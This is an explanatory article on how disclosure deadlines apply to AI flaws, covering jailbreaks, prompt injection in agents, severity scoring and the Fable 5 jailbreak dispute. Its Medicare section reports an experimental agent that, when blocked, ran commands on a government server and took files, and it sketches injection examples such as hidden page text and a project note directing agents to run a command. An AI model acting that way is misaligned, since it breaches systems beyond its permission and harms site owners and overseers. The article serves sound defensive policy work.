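# Severity-based disclosure timelines for AI flaws, from jailbreaks to remote code execution in agents

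## What a disclosure timeline is and which AI flaws it covers

A disclosure timeline is the schedule from the day someone finds a software flaw to the day its details become public. It sets how long the vendor, the company or project behind the software, has to fix the flaw and when anyone else may learn of it. The practice comes from computer security, where many finders report to the vendor first and publish later, either by agreement or once a deadline has passed. This is called coordinated disclosure, and the period of secrecy before publication is called the embargo.

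The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988, describes the disclosure process in *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. It begins when someone finds a vulnerability, a defect that lets a person break a security boundary such as the one protecting another person's data. The finder then keeps asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

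### One report, from discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that a doctored picture makes a popular photo viewer run commands hidden in the file. She sends a report to the vendor's security address, which must include enough detail for a stranger to repeat her result. Mindgard, a firm that tests AI systems for weaknesses, lists the usual contents in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*: the impact, the affected versions, steps to reproduce the flaw, suggested remedies and a minimal proof of concept. In this case, the proof of concept would be a picture that makes the viewer do something harmless, such as open the calculator.

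The vendor should then acknowledge the report, but some never do. Mindgard asks for an answer within seven days. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from independent researchers and passes them on to vendors, writes again after five business days without a reply. Its *Disclosure Policy* allows it to publish fifteen business days after the first contact if it has exhausted all reasonable means of reaching anyone at the vendor. A lone researcher can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. Its staff try to verify the report and decide whether to take the case. They turn down some valid reports because the severity is low or time is short, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.

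The next step is triage, in which the vendor's engineers check whether the report is accurate and decide how urgent it is. They then write and test a repair, sometimes with the finder's help. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, often proposes the corrected code. If the vendor runs the software on its own servers, the repair reaches everyone at once. The photo viewer runs on its users' machines, however, so each user has to install the update. In *Policy and Disclosure*, which announces Project Zero's current rules, Silvanovich (2026) calls the delay between release and installation the "patch gap".

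Coordinators disagree about who should get a private warning in the meantime. CERT/CC tells anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products are not vulnerable, and it may alert operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk. Project Zero by default does not share its reports with third parties, because it has seen sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. For open-source software, a finder can use two private mailing lists to alert, all at once, many of the organisations that package the same code into their own versions of Linux and similar operating systems. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the rules for both lists.

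When the embargo ends, the vendor, finder or coordinator publishes an advisory. Users who have not yet updated can read why they should, but attackers can also use the advisory to find the flaw. Attackers may not need it, because language models can help them work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that Silvanovich treats the time from patch to attack as zero, an assumption she calls reasonable but imperfect.

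### Why finders set deadlines

Under the older form of coordinated disclosure, the vendor decided when a flaw's details came out. Google's researchers worked that way for more than a decade before Project Zero existed. Many repairs took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero's FAQ (2019). When the Zero Day Initiative set its first deadline, of six months, it was likewise holding around 120 flaws that vendors had not repaired, some of them three years old, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*.

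Some finders lost patience and published at once, often with working attack code. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sympathetically explains that, without a responsible way to publish, people who discover flaws often feel they have no other way to make the vendor act. A deadline is a compromise that gives the vendor time before publication and gives the finder a date that the vendor cannot move at will. CERT/CC adopted such a rule early, announcing it on a public security mailing list in October 2000.

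The case for a deadline assumes that attackers are likely to find a reported flaw independently. If they do, every week of delay leaves users exposed without their knowledge, whereas a slow repair does users little harm if only the finder and the vendor know of the flaw. Project Zero concluded that independent discovery happens often enough to matter, while conceding that nobody can know for certain whether an attacker had found a given flaw first.

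Vendors have responded to disclosure deadlines. By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 vulnerabilities under a 90-day deadline and published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors had met the deadline in 95.5% of cases. It also saw one vendor's response become 40% faster over seven years. The Zero Day Initiative says that shortening its own deadline from 180 days to 120 helped reduce the time vendors take. Both organisations were reporting on their own rules, and neither had a comparison group. Part of the gain may also have come from delaying other finders' reports, since Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline.

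One objection to disclosure deadlines is that publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. Project Zero's long-standing reply was that its reports usually describe one flaw in a chain, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could have managed without the report. That reply looks weaker now that language models do some of the skilled work. Silvanovich accepts that a sudden move to short deadlines could hurt users while vendors are still learning to repair flaws faster, so Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages.

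### The fixed windows at the end of 2026

Four windows come up again and again in discussions of disclosure.

| Body | Window | What happens when it closes |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days from the first report | CERT/CC publishes, with or without a repair |
| Project Zero | 90 days from the report; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Project Zero publishes the technical details, with or without a repair |
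| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days for the vendor to repair the flaw | If the vendor has no repair and no reasonable explanation, the programme publishes a limited advisory with protective measures |
| Openwall lists | At most 14 days; under 7 preferred | The finder must post enough detail for others to repair the flaw |

Openwall's 14 days and the Zero Day Initiative's 120 days are not directly comparable, because the first covers only the last stretch of the process and the second must cover all the repair work. Openwall's lists are for flaws that are about to become public, and it asks finders to consider telling the original developers first so that a fix is ready for distributors to apply. Embargoes on the lists averaged 7.17 days across 44 reports between January and July 2025, though Openwall's statistics include one that lasted more than 20 days.

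Project Zero changed its disclosure window on 13 November 2026. Until then, its *90+30 policy* gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch and set publication for 30 days after the patch came out. Project Zero now publishes on day 90 regardless of when the vendor patches. If a vendor patches on day 83, the details appear on day 90 instead of day 113. If it patches on day 47, they appear on day 90 instead of day 77, unless it asks for an earlier date. For now, the new rule is harsher on slow vendors and slightly gentler on quick ones. Its main attraction for Project Zero is that nobody has to argue about whether a flaw counts as repaired, at a time when the team finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

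All of these windows have exceptions. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. Project Zero applies a seven-day deadline to flaws under active attack. It has also made rare exceptions for hardware, as with the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, whose details it withheld for 216 days.

AI security firms have adopted disclosure timelines but have not agreed on a length. HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* gives vendors 60 days, or 45 if they do not respond. Mindgard's policy sets a 90-day deadline but also promises to publish after 30 days, and it is hard to see how a vendor should reconcile the two. OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for flaws it finds in other people's software. It explained in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that its models would find more complex flaws, which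 might take longer to resolve.

Disclosure windows are generally getting shorter. The desktop software project GNOME (2026) cut its window from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from August 2026. Some open-source developers would go further. Jeremy Stanley, writing on a public security list in April 2026, was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as trivially discoverable by others, and so to drop embargoes for such flaws. Dahlman (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, answered that it matters whether the finder used a small model on a home computer or tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. He added that AI speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them, so dropping the embargo would mostly interrupt the people working on fixes. CERT/CC has written that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter limit would not realistically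 help.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and code execution

These rules were all developed for flaws like the one in the photo viewer. AI systems can have flaws of that kind, and they also have other kinds.

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes text in response to a request. An agent is a language model connected to tools it can use to act, such as a mailbox, a browser or a command line. An agent that can read a calendar and send mail can move a dentist's appointment, so its mistakes can change things outside the conversation.

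A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards were meant to prevent. For example, suppose a publisher instructs a chatbot for readers of crime novels never to name the murderer. A reader jailbreaks it by asking for a bedtime story in which the detective explains the case, and the chatbot includes the name. The safeguards that matter in practice prevent worse things, such as help with weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited requests.

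Prompt injection works by placing instructions in material that a model reads. For example, someone could add an instruction to a web page, in white text on a white background, that every summary of the page must end with a limerick. When a visitor asks her assistant for a summary, it ends with a limerick because the model treats the stranger's instruction as part of her request.

Remote code execution is an outsider's ability to run commands of their choice on someone else's machine. Suppose a programmer downloads a project and asks a coding agent to tidy it up. A stranger has left a line in the project's notes telling any agent to run a command that opens the calculator, and the agent runs it. The command could instead have copied her passwords. Prompt injection led to code execution here, but each can occur without the other. The limerick was a case of prompt injection that needed no command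 line, while the photo viewer can be made to run an attacker's code even though it contains no model.

A jailbreak differs most clearly from a code execution flaw in who attacks whom. The reader with the bedtime story is both the user and the attacker, working against the publisher's rules. If anyone is harmed, it will be a third person he injures using what he learned. The programmer is the victim, because she used the agent as its developer intended and an outsider turned it against her. A warning would let her switch the agent off until it is fixed, whereas warning all users about a jailbreak also reaches the people most likely to try it.

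The distinction between jailbreaks and hidden instructions is not always clear, because one attack can contain both. An outsider may use a jailbreak to get a hidden instruction past an agent's safeguards.

### CVE and CVSS

CVE is a public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier made up of a year and a number. CVE-2020-1027, for example, is a flaw in Windows that attackers were already exploiting when Project Zero reported it. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers. Many are vendors who number the flaws in their own products, and CERT/CC assigns an identifier when no affected vendor is an authority or when one declines. The record then goes to the public and to the National Vulnerability Database, which the US government maintains. An identifier ensures that vendors, users and scanning tools all refer to the same flaw, but it doesn't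 set a deadline.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The scorer answers questions such as whether the attack works over a network, whether the victim has to do something first, and how badly the attack damages the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into a score, with 7.0 to 8.9 counting as high and 9.0 or above as critical. Under CVSS version 3.1, a flaw that gives an attacker full control once the victim opens a file typically scores 7.8. A flaw that gives the same control over a network, with no action by the victim, scores 9.8. Scorers do not always agree, even on flaws like these that suit the questions. The questions fit the bedtime story badly because the reader did not break into anything and every computer involved worked normally.

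Even for conventional software, finders have not agreed on whether more serious flaws should have shorter disclosure deadlines. Within the same three days in November 2026, Project Zero kept a single deadline for all the flaws it reports, while Anthropic, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), announced a shorter one for flaws it rates high or critical. It is harder to decide whether jailbreaks and code execution flaws should have the same deadline, because they differ in who carries out the attack, who can act on a warning, and how much harm they do.

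## Separate deadlines for repair, warning and publication

Someone who calls a flaw urgent may mean that the vendor should fix it soon, that the people at risk should hear about it soon, or that its technical details should be public soon. Each of these has its own deadline. The vendor must remove or contain the flaw by the repair deadline. Affected users, other vendors or authorities must learn that the flaw exists by the warning deadline. The technical details may become public after the publication deadline.

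Finders often set a publication deadline and rely on it to get the flaw repaired too, because they can decide when to publish but cannot make a vendor write code. Project Zero's 90-day deadline, for example, binds only Project Zero. A vendor that patches on day 120 has broken no promise, but its customers have spent 30 days running software with a publicly known flaw. A single deadline works less well with severity tiers, because shortening it for severe flaws also means publishing the most dangerous details sooner, whether or not that helps anyone.

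If a hospital uses the photo viewer with the doctored-picture flaw to look at scans, the vendor should start on a repair tonight, and the hospital should hear tomorrow that its staff must not open pictures from outside until the repair arrives. Neither step requires publishing the doctored picture. A warning can leave out most of what an attacker needs, but attackers can still learn from it which program to examine, and private warnings sometimes leak.

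More severe flaws have shorter deadlines for repair and warning because each day of exposure does more harm, while the effort of having an engineer work through the weekend or phoning an affected hospital stays about the same. These deadlines can only be shortened so far, since a hurried patch can fail and a hurried warning can be wrong. Greater severity can be a reason to delay publication, but it is never a reason to start a repair or warning later.

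### Why severity can argue for early or late publication

One argument for early publication is that users can protect themselves. They can switch off the affected feature, block the attack, or search their records for signs that someone has already used it. A warning without details of the attack is enough for users to switch off the feature, but often not enough for them to block the attack or find past uses of it. An administrator who wants to write a filter, or check that the vendor's patch works, needs to know what the attack looks like. Publication also puts pressure on the vendor to fix the flaw. Both benefits are greater for more severe flaws.

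The main risk of publication, that the details will help attackers, also grows with severity, because more attackers will find a severe flaw worth exploiting. The publication date therefore matters a great deal for a severe flaw, but severity alone doesn't determine what the date should be. That depends on how many users are still exposed, what those users could do with the details, and whether attackers already know the flaw or could easily discover it.

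A small calculation shows how these factors interact. All its figures are invented for illustration. Let the total harm from a flaw be

H = L ∫ K(t) u(t) dt,

where t is the number of days since the finder's report. K(t) is the chance that attackers know the flaw on day t, and u(t) is the share of users still exposed. L is the harm done per day if attackers know the flaw and every user is exposed, so it stands for severity. Before publication, K(t) = 1 − exp(−0.01t), which means that attackers working on their own would take 100 days on average to find the flaw. After publication, K = 1.

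Flaw A is in a service that the vendor runs on its own servers, and the vendor repairs it for everyone on day 10. By then the chance that attackers have found it is still under 10%, and the total harm is about 0.48L. Publishing on day 10 or later adds no harm because no one is still exposed, but publishing on day 0 would have raised the total to 10L. If the vendor had taken 20 days to repair the flaw, the harm would have roughly quadrupled to about 1.9L, even with the details kept private throughout.

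Flaw B is in a program that runs on users' own machines. The vendor releases a patch on day 10, and the share of users still exposed then halves every 20 days. Publishing on day 10 causes a total harm of about 29.3L, nearly all of it to people who have not installed the patch. Waiting until day 40, when about 35% of users remain exposed, reduces it to about 14.4L.

The case for waiting to publish assumes that attackers cannot work out the flaw from the patch and that publication does not make anyone install the patch sooner. The table shows what happens without the first assumption, without the second, and without both. Where publication speeds up installation, the share of exposed users halves every 10 days from the publication date.

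| Assumptions about flaw B | Harm if published on day 10 | Harm if published on day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch does not reveal the flaw; publication does not affect installation | 29.3L | 14.4L |
| Patch reveals the flaw; publication does not affect installation | 29.3L | 29.3L |
| Patch does not reveal the flaw; publication halves installation time | 14.9L | 9.3L |
| Patch reveals the flaw; publication halves installation time | 14.9L | 24.2L |

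If the patch reveals the flaw, attackers know everything from day 10 and waiting to publish gains nothing. If publication instead makes users install the patch faster, publishing on day 10 causes about 14.9L of harm, close to the 14.4L from waiting under the original assumptions. Waiting still causes less harm in this case, because publishing on day 40 would also lead the remaining users to install faster, reducing the harm to 9.3L. Early publication causes less harm than waiting only in the last row, where the advisory gives users useful information but tells attackers nothing they couldn't learn from the patch.

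Project Zero assumes that a patch gives the flaw away at once, which would put most of its reports in the second or fourth row. It is less clear whether publication speeds up installation. Kenna Security, a vendor of vulnerability management software, and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. According to a press release carried by TMCnet (2020), they found that publishing attack code before a patch was available did not make companies feel more urgency to fix the problem. Companies have nothing to install when attack code appears before a patch, so this is a harsher test than an advisory that appears after one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that users respond to publication.

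Severity does not affect which of the two publication dates is better, because a flaw ten times as severe does ten times as much harm in every cell. It can matter indirectly if attackers search harder for more valuable flaws. If they found flaw B in 10 days on average instead of 100, the harm under the first row's assumptions would be 32.5L with publication on day 10 and 29.8L with publication on day 40, so most of the benefit of waiting would disappear.

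*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a related conclusion using a game between software vendors, users and a hacker. In this game, the vendor discloses a flaw by releasing an update, and each user decides whether the protection is worth the trouble of installing it. Disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unpatched flaws with little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, the update may reveal a flaw the hacker would not otherwise have found, which he can then use against users who have not installed the update.

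### How a publication deadline affects the vendor

The calculation so far assumes that the vendor patches on day 10 whatever anyone publishes. On that assumption, never publishing flaw B would do even less harm, about 9.1L in the first row. But a vendor with no deadline may take longer. If it took 100 days, the harm would reach about 36.8L before any user could install a patch, which is more than any figure in the table.

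In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modeled a social planner, such as CERT/CC, that chooses how long to keep a flaw private, and a vendor that responds by choosing when to release the patch. The planner wants to keep the total cost to society low, whereas the vendor cares about its own costs.

In simplified notation, the planner publishes on day T and the vendor releases its patch on day τ. The patch costs the vendor C(τ), which is higher for earlier dates because hurried work is expensive. Users lose D(τ, T), which grows if the patch comes later. The vendor bears only a fraction λ of those losses, for example through lost sales, so it picks the τ that minimises C(τ) + λD(τ, T) rather than the cost to society, C(τ) + D(τ, T).

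The vendor delays the patch as long as another day saves it more in development costs than it adds to its share of the users' losses. Since that share, λ, is less than 1, the vendor usually patches later than would be best for everyone. The planner can't order the vendor to hurry, but it can bring forward the publication date, T. Each further day without a patch then does more damage, some of which falls on the vendor, so the vendor patches sooner. The planner's best policy is to shorten the private period, sometimes until the patch and the publication fall on the same day.

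A longer private period does not always improve the patch's quality, even in a version of the model where the vendor also chooses that quality and a better patch leads more users to install it.

Another version of the model lets some users protect themselves before the patch arrives, for example by switching off a feature. This gives the planner more leverage and shortens the private period further. Yet total harm can rise, because the users who can protect themselves make early publication more attractive, which leaves those who cannot exposed. A hospital with its own security team may benefit from early details of a flaw in the photo viewer, while a dentist without one is worse off.

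The model supports having a deadline, but not necessarily a shorter one for more severe flaws. A more severe flaw causes larger losses for both users and the vendor, so the vendor already has more reason to hurry. Publishing before the patch is ready also does more damage. The best date could be earlier or later, depending on how strongly the vendor responds.

The fraction λ probably differs between the two kinds of AI flaw. The programmer attacked through her own coding agent is a customer who may switch vendors, while someone hurt with the help of a jailbroken chatbot may never have been a customer. The vendor may still face bad press or lawsuits, but if λ is smaller for jailbreaks, vendors need more outside pressure to repair them. Publishing the jailbreak is an awkward way to apply that pressure, because it informs attackers, while the people they would hurt can rarely use the details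 to protect themselves.

### What vendors did when flaws became public

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) estimates how disclosure changes the speed at which vendors release patches in practice. Two of its four authors also worked on the model. The data came from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, a security website whose mailing list carried many reports directly from the people who found the flaws.

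Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch. Instant disclosure, with no private period, brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. Vendors therefore seem to feel the pressure assumed in the model, and they seem to tend to deal with severe flaws first even without formal tiers.

The result supports instant publication less strongly than it appears to. In the earlier illustration, suppose a vendor would need 90 days to repair a flaw on its own servers if nobody published, with harm of about 30.7L. If instant publication brings the repair forward by 29 days, attackers know about the flaw for all of the remaining 61 days and the harm is 61L, about twice as much despite the faster repair. A deadline can avoid this added harm because the vendor hurries to beat it while the details are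 still private, and Project Zero's record suggests that most vendors will do so.

These figures are also two decades old and concern ordinary software. The study did not randomly assign flaws to early or late disclosure, so finders may have published easily repaired flaws sooner, which would make disclosure look more effective than it was. The study also measured when vendors released patches, but harm to users depends partly on when they install them.

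A second study, *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012), makes the finding about severity more precise. It used records from the US National Vulnerability Database, the government's emergency response team and vendors' websites to fit a survival model, a statistical method that here estimated how long vendors took to release a patch. Vendors patched flaws that seriously threatened the secrecy or correctness of data faster than flaws that seriously threatened the availability of a service. Vendors' priorities therefore depended partly on the type of harm, which a single severity score may not show.

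In the data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC may have had better lines of communication with vendors, and that its analysis of each flaw may have helped them. This matters for warnings because a prompt report can still get a slow response if the vendor doesn't know the sender or the report reaches the wrong person.

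### A late warning: the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent used a weakness that nobody had reported to the vendor for repair, so this was an incident rather than a reported flaw. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, lists it as Incident 1707. Both repair and publication had to wait for a warning that only OpenAI could give.

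The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI was testing internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. According to the company's statement, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent's task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. When the website blocked its access to some of the data, the agent found a way to run commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened anyone's medical records.

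OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach at the time. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July, the company began searching its earlier training and test runs for other victims. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), citing documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the search had found the Medicare breach by 12 August. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 29 days later and almost twelve weeks after the breach.

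OpenAI explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry in October. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This reason has some merit. OpenAI was reviewing an enormous number of runs and has since informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Sending each of them a vague or mistaken notice would have made many security teams search for problems that might not exist.

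In this case, though, the extra month did not produce a reliable account. OpenAI's email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys that open other systems. Its public statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An early notice marked as provisional would also have needed correcting, but Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could have begun investigating in August. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He told the inquiry that the company had learned to inform people even when its information is incomplete.

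The agency acted fairly quickly once it had read the email. Its staff saw the message on Friday 11 September, and by Monday they were checking the report and strengthening the system's defences, without waiting for full confirmation, which came on Tuesday. Most of the time between discovery and repair work had therefore passed before anyone at the agency knew about the problem. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, after the agency had had almost two weeks to work on the system in private.

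Severity alone would not have given this case a short warning deadline. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the website held no individual medical records. But OpenAI could not be sure of the impact in August, and grading severity by confirmed harm would have taken as long as the investigation. A warning deadline that starts only after the grade is settled gives the least protection when the facts are least certain. The deadline could instead run from discovery, with the flaw graded by the worst outcome that the evidence has not yet ruled out. Under that rule, an outsider running commands on a government server would call for a warning within days.

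Even a prompt email might have been slow to reach senior officials. OpenAI wrote to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". The agency's staff check that inbox once a day, and they opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the matter nine days after the email.

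## How the severity of a jailbreak is graded

A deadline that depends on severity needs a grade that finders, vendors and governments can agree on. Software vulnerabilities have CVSS, despite its faults, but jailbreaks had nothing comparable in June 2026. That month, the US government and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disagreed so sharply about one jailbreak that all users lost access to a new model for more than two weeks.

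### The Fable 5 affair

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a model that it says finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they flag as harmful.

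Two days later, Amazon called US officials about a report in which its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday 12 June, the government tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. By evening, the government had imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either version, even those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. CyberScoop reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic and the Commerce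 Department agreed to terms that included new safeguards. Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what Amazon's researchers obtained. Their prompts led the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic considers this routine defensive work that its classifiers block only as a precaution. Before Anthropic had examined the evidence, it described the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" supported only by verbal evidence, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

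The administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner" and treated it as a national security threat. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the bypass as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. An administration official said other models were not national security threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set.

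Amazon, whose report started the affair, did not say publicly how severe it thought the bypass was. Its spokesman said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details. Amazon also did not confirm that it had tested the model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

One outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, did read the report. She got a copy from Anthropic and said the company was not paying her, according to an account that Willison (2026) quotes. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask. Her reading supports Anthropic's, though she got the evidence from one of the two parties.

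Anthropic's main argument is based on a comparison with weaker models. It gave them the same tasks and found that many, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't have got from a model already on the market. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale.

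Anthropic repaired the bypass anyway by training a new classifier. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agree that, as a whole, they are extraordinarily strong. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post does not claim this.

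Anthropic graded the bypass by what it had produced, while the official's remark about Mythos suggests that the government graded it by what lay behind the safeguards and took it as a sign that more could come out. That inference is plausible, since even a bypass that produces little shows that the safeguards can be passed. Anthropic's answer is that its classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, so a prompt that only just gets past them reaches only this "safety margin". Anthropic calls such a jailbreak minor, as distinct from a universal one or a narrow harmful one, which unblocks a single dangerous behaviour. It classes every bypass of Fable reported by the end of June as minor. Only further testing can show whether a variant of a minor jailbreak would reach something worse, and the government had about a day to decide.

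### Anthropic's draft scale

Disputes like this one also happen in private. Adam Gleave, who leads the safety non-profit FAR.AI, tests models for many of the large developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he writes that the developers listen but contest the severity of what testers find. Without a common scale, each side can rely only on its own judgement.

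In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had been working on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. That month it also opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable. CJS covers only jailbreaks that unblock help with cyberattacks, not those that yield advice on poisons, for example. It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

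The scorer begins with **capability gain**, which is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners, public attack kits and other AI models. A jailbreak scores 4, the maximum, if misuse would have severe consequences and it either produces work at the level of a domain expert or significantly speeds up such experts. Unreliable output lowers the score. For example, if the model returns ten supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert can tell which two are real, the attacker still has to supply the expert judgement. If the score is zero, the scorer stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however widespread or easy to use it is.

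If there is some gain, the scorer then rates the jailbreak's **breadth**, the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack it works for. A jailbreak that helps with a single vulnerability scores 0. Breadth matters partly because a real attack usually takes several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to help with all of them.

**Ease of weaponization** measures how easily an attacker who already knows the technique can turn it into a working attack. It concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in attacking computers. A jailbreak can therefore help the best hackers and still score low on ease if it takes patient prompting and many retries.

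The last factor is **discoverability**, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique gets the highest score if it is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public, and 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

The scorer adds the four numbers to get a provisional level, which can be raised by discretion but never lowered. Anthropic lists three possible reasons for raising it: a single output may be grave enough to demand a response on its own, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software; there may be no quick fix; or the jailbreak may combine with other unrepaired ones into something worse. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale: a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across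 many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while help with a database attack taken from common tutorials is CJS-0.

The floor stops a vendor from arguing a bad score down after the scores are added, but the vendor can still dispute the individual scores. The first step leaves the most room for argument, since grading ends there if the vendor can show that another tool does the same job.

Discoverability raises a different problem if deadlines are based on the scale. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher reports privately scores 0 on this axis, then gets the maximum score once she publishes it. The publication deadline would therefore depend on a grade that publication itself changes. Someone else could also discover the jailbreak independently while it is confidential, which is the risk behind Project Zero's deadlines. For the repair deadline, it would be safer to score discoverability by how hard the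 technique is to find, regardless of whether it has been published.

Adding the scores also lets a high score on one axis offset a low score on another. A jailbreak that is public, easy to use and broad but offers only a slight gain could get the same total as one that gives experts a great deal of help but is known to only one researcher. The total may be a good guide to who is at risk this week, but it is a poor guide to how severe the harm could become.

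Anthropic illustrates the first step with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program that let outsiders run commands on servers across the internet and became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same finding by a jailbroken model today would have zero gain and a severity level of zero.

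Under the same rule, Amazon's bypass would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are sound. That grade would not be independent support for Anthropic's position, because Anthropic wrote the draft in the weeks after the affair and based it on the argument it had been making to the government.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

By November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, a successor of sorts that also deals with cyberattacks. The forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari in *Explained*. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls Anthropic's draft "strikingly similar" but notes that nobody has confirmed a link. The scorer gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3.

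| Score | What earns a 0 | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | Attacks about as capable as those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, with no redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
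| Ease of discovery | Great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up |

The first two scores make up severity and the last two likelihood, and the scorer combines them into a rating from low to critical. As Tom's Hardware describes it, the framework differs from Anthropic's draft in two useful ways. First, capability gain limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating, so a jailbreak that adds little capability can't be rated serious just because it is popular and easy to use, and one that adds a lot can't be rated low just because it is obscure. Second, the discovery score depends on how hard it is to find the technique, which avoids the problem with confidential reports.

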